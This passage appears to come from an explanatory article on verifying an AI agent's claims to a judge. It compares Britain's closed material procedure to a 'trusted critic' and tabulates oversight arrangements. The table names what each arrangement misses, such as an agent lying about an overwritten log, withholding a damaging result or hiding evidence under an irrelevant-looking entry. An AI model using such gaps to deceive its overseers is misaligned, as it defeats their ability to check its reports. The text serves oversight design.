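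British courts have a human version of this arrangement, called a closed material procedure. The court considers evidence that is too sensitive to show to one of the parties, and a security-cleared lawyer, the special advocate, reads it and represents that party's interests, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Closed Material Procedure* (2024). The ministry's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022) says the usual alternative was to exclude the evidence from the case. After reading the evidence, the advocate needs permission to consult the client, who may be the only person able to contradict it. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that this often makes it impossible for the advocate to challenge the secret case. In April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those in practice in England, Wales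 and Northern Ireland, refused new appointments until the government dealt with defects in the system, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports. An AI critic could question the agent freely, because the agent has already seen the evidence, but like the advocate it would have difficulty consulting anyone else. For example, it couldn't ask the billing department what an unfamiliar name in the log refers to without disclosing part of the log.

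### The arrangements compared

These arrangements miss different things, so a developer can combine them. For example, an index could show that the agent has left out a signed record.

| Arrangement | What the developer relies on | What can escape the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on request | A complete index that the agent didn't write | Evidence under an entry that looks irrelevant, such as the settings file |
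| Random inspection of a sealed log | Entries that were true when sealed, or a second copy | A rare exception, such as one billing query in 1,000 lines |
| Repeating the observation | An unchanged environment | A lie about the overwritten log |
| Records signed by the tool | An honest signer with a secure key | A damaging result that the agent doesn't show |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An honest signer and a well-chosen statement | Use of the table under another name, if the statement covers only one name |
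| Burden of proof | Genuine and complete copies of what the agent shows | Damaging evidence that the agent never mentions |
| Trusted critic | The critic's honesty and discretion | Little escapes the critic, but it may be unable to explain a fault to the judge |
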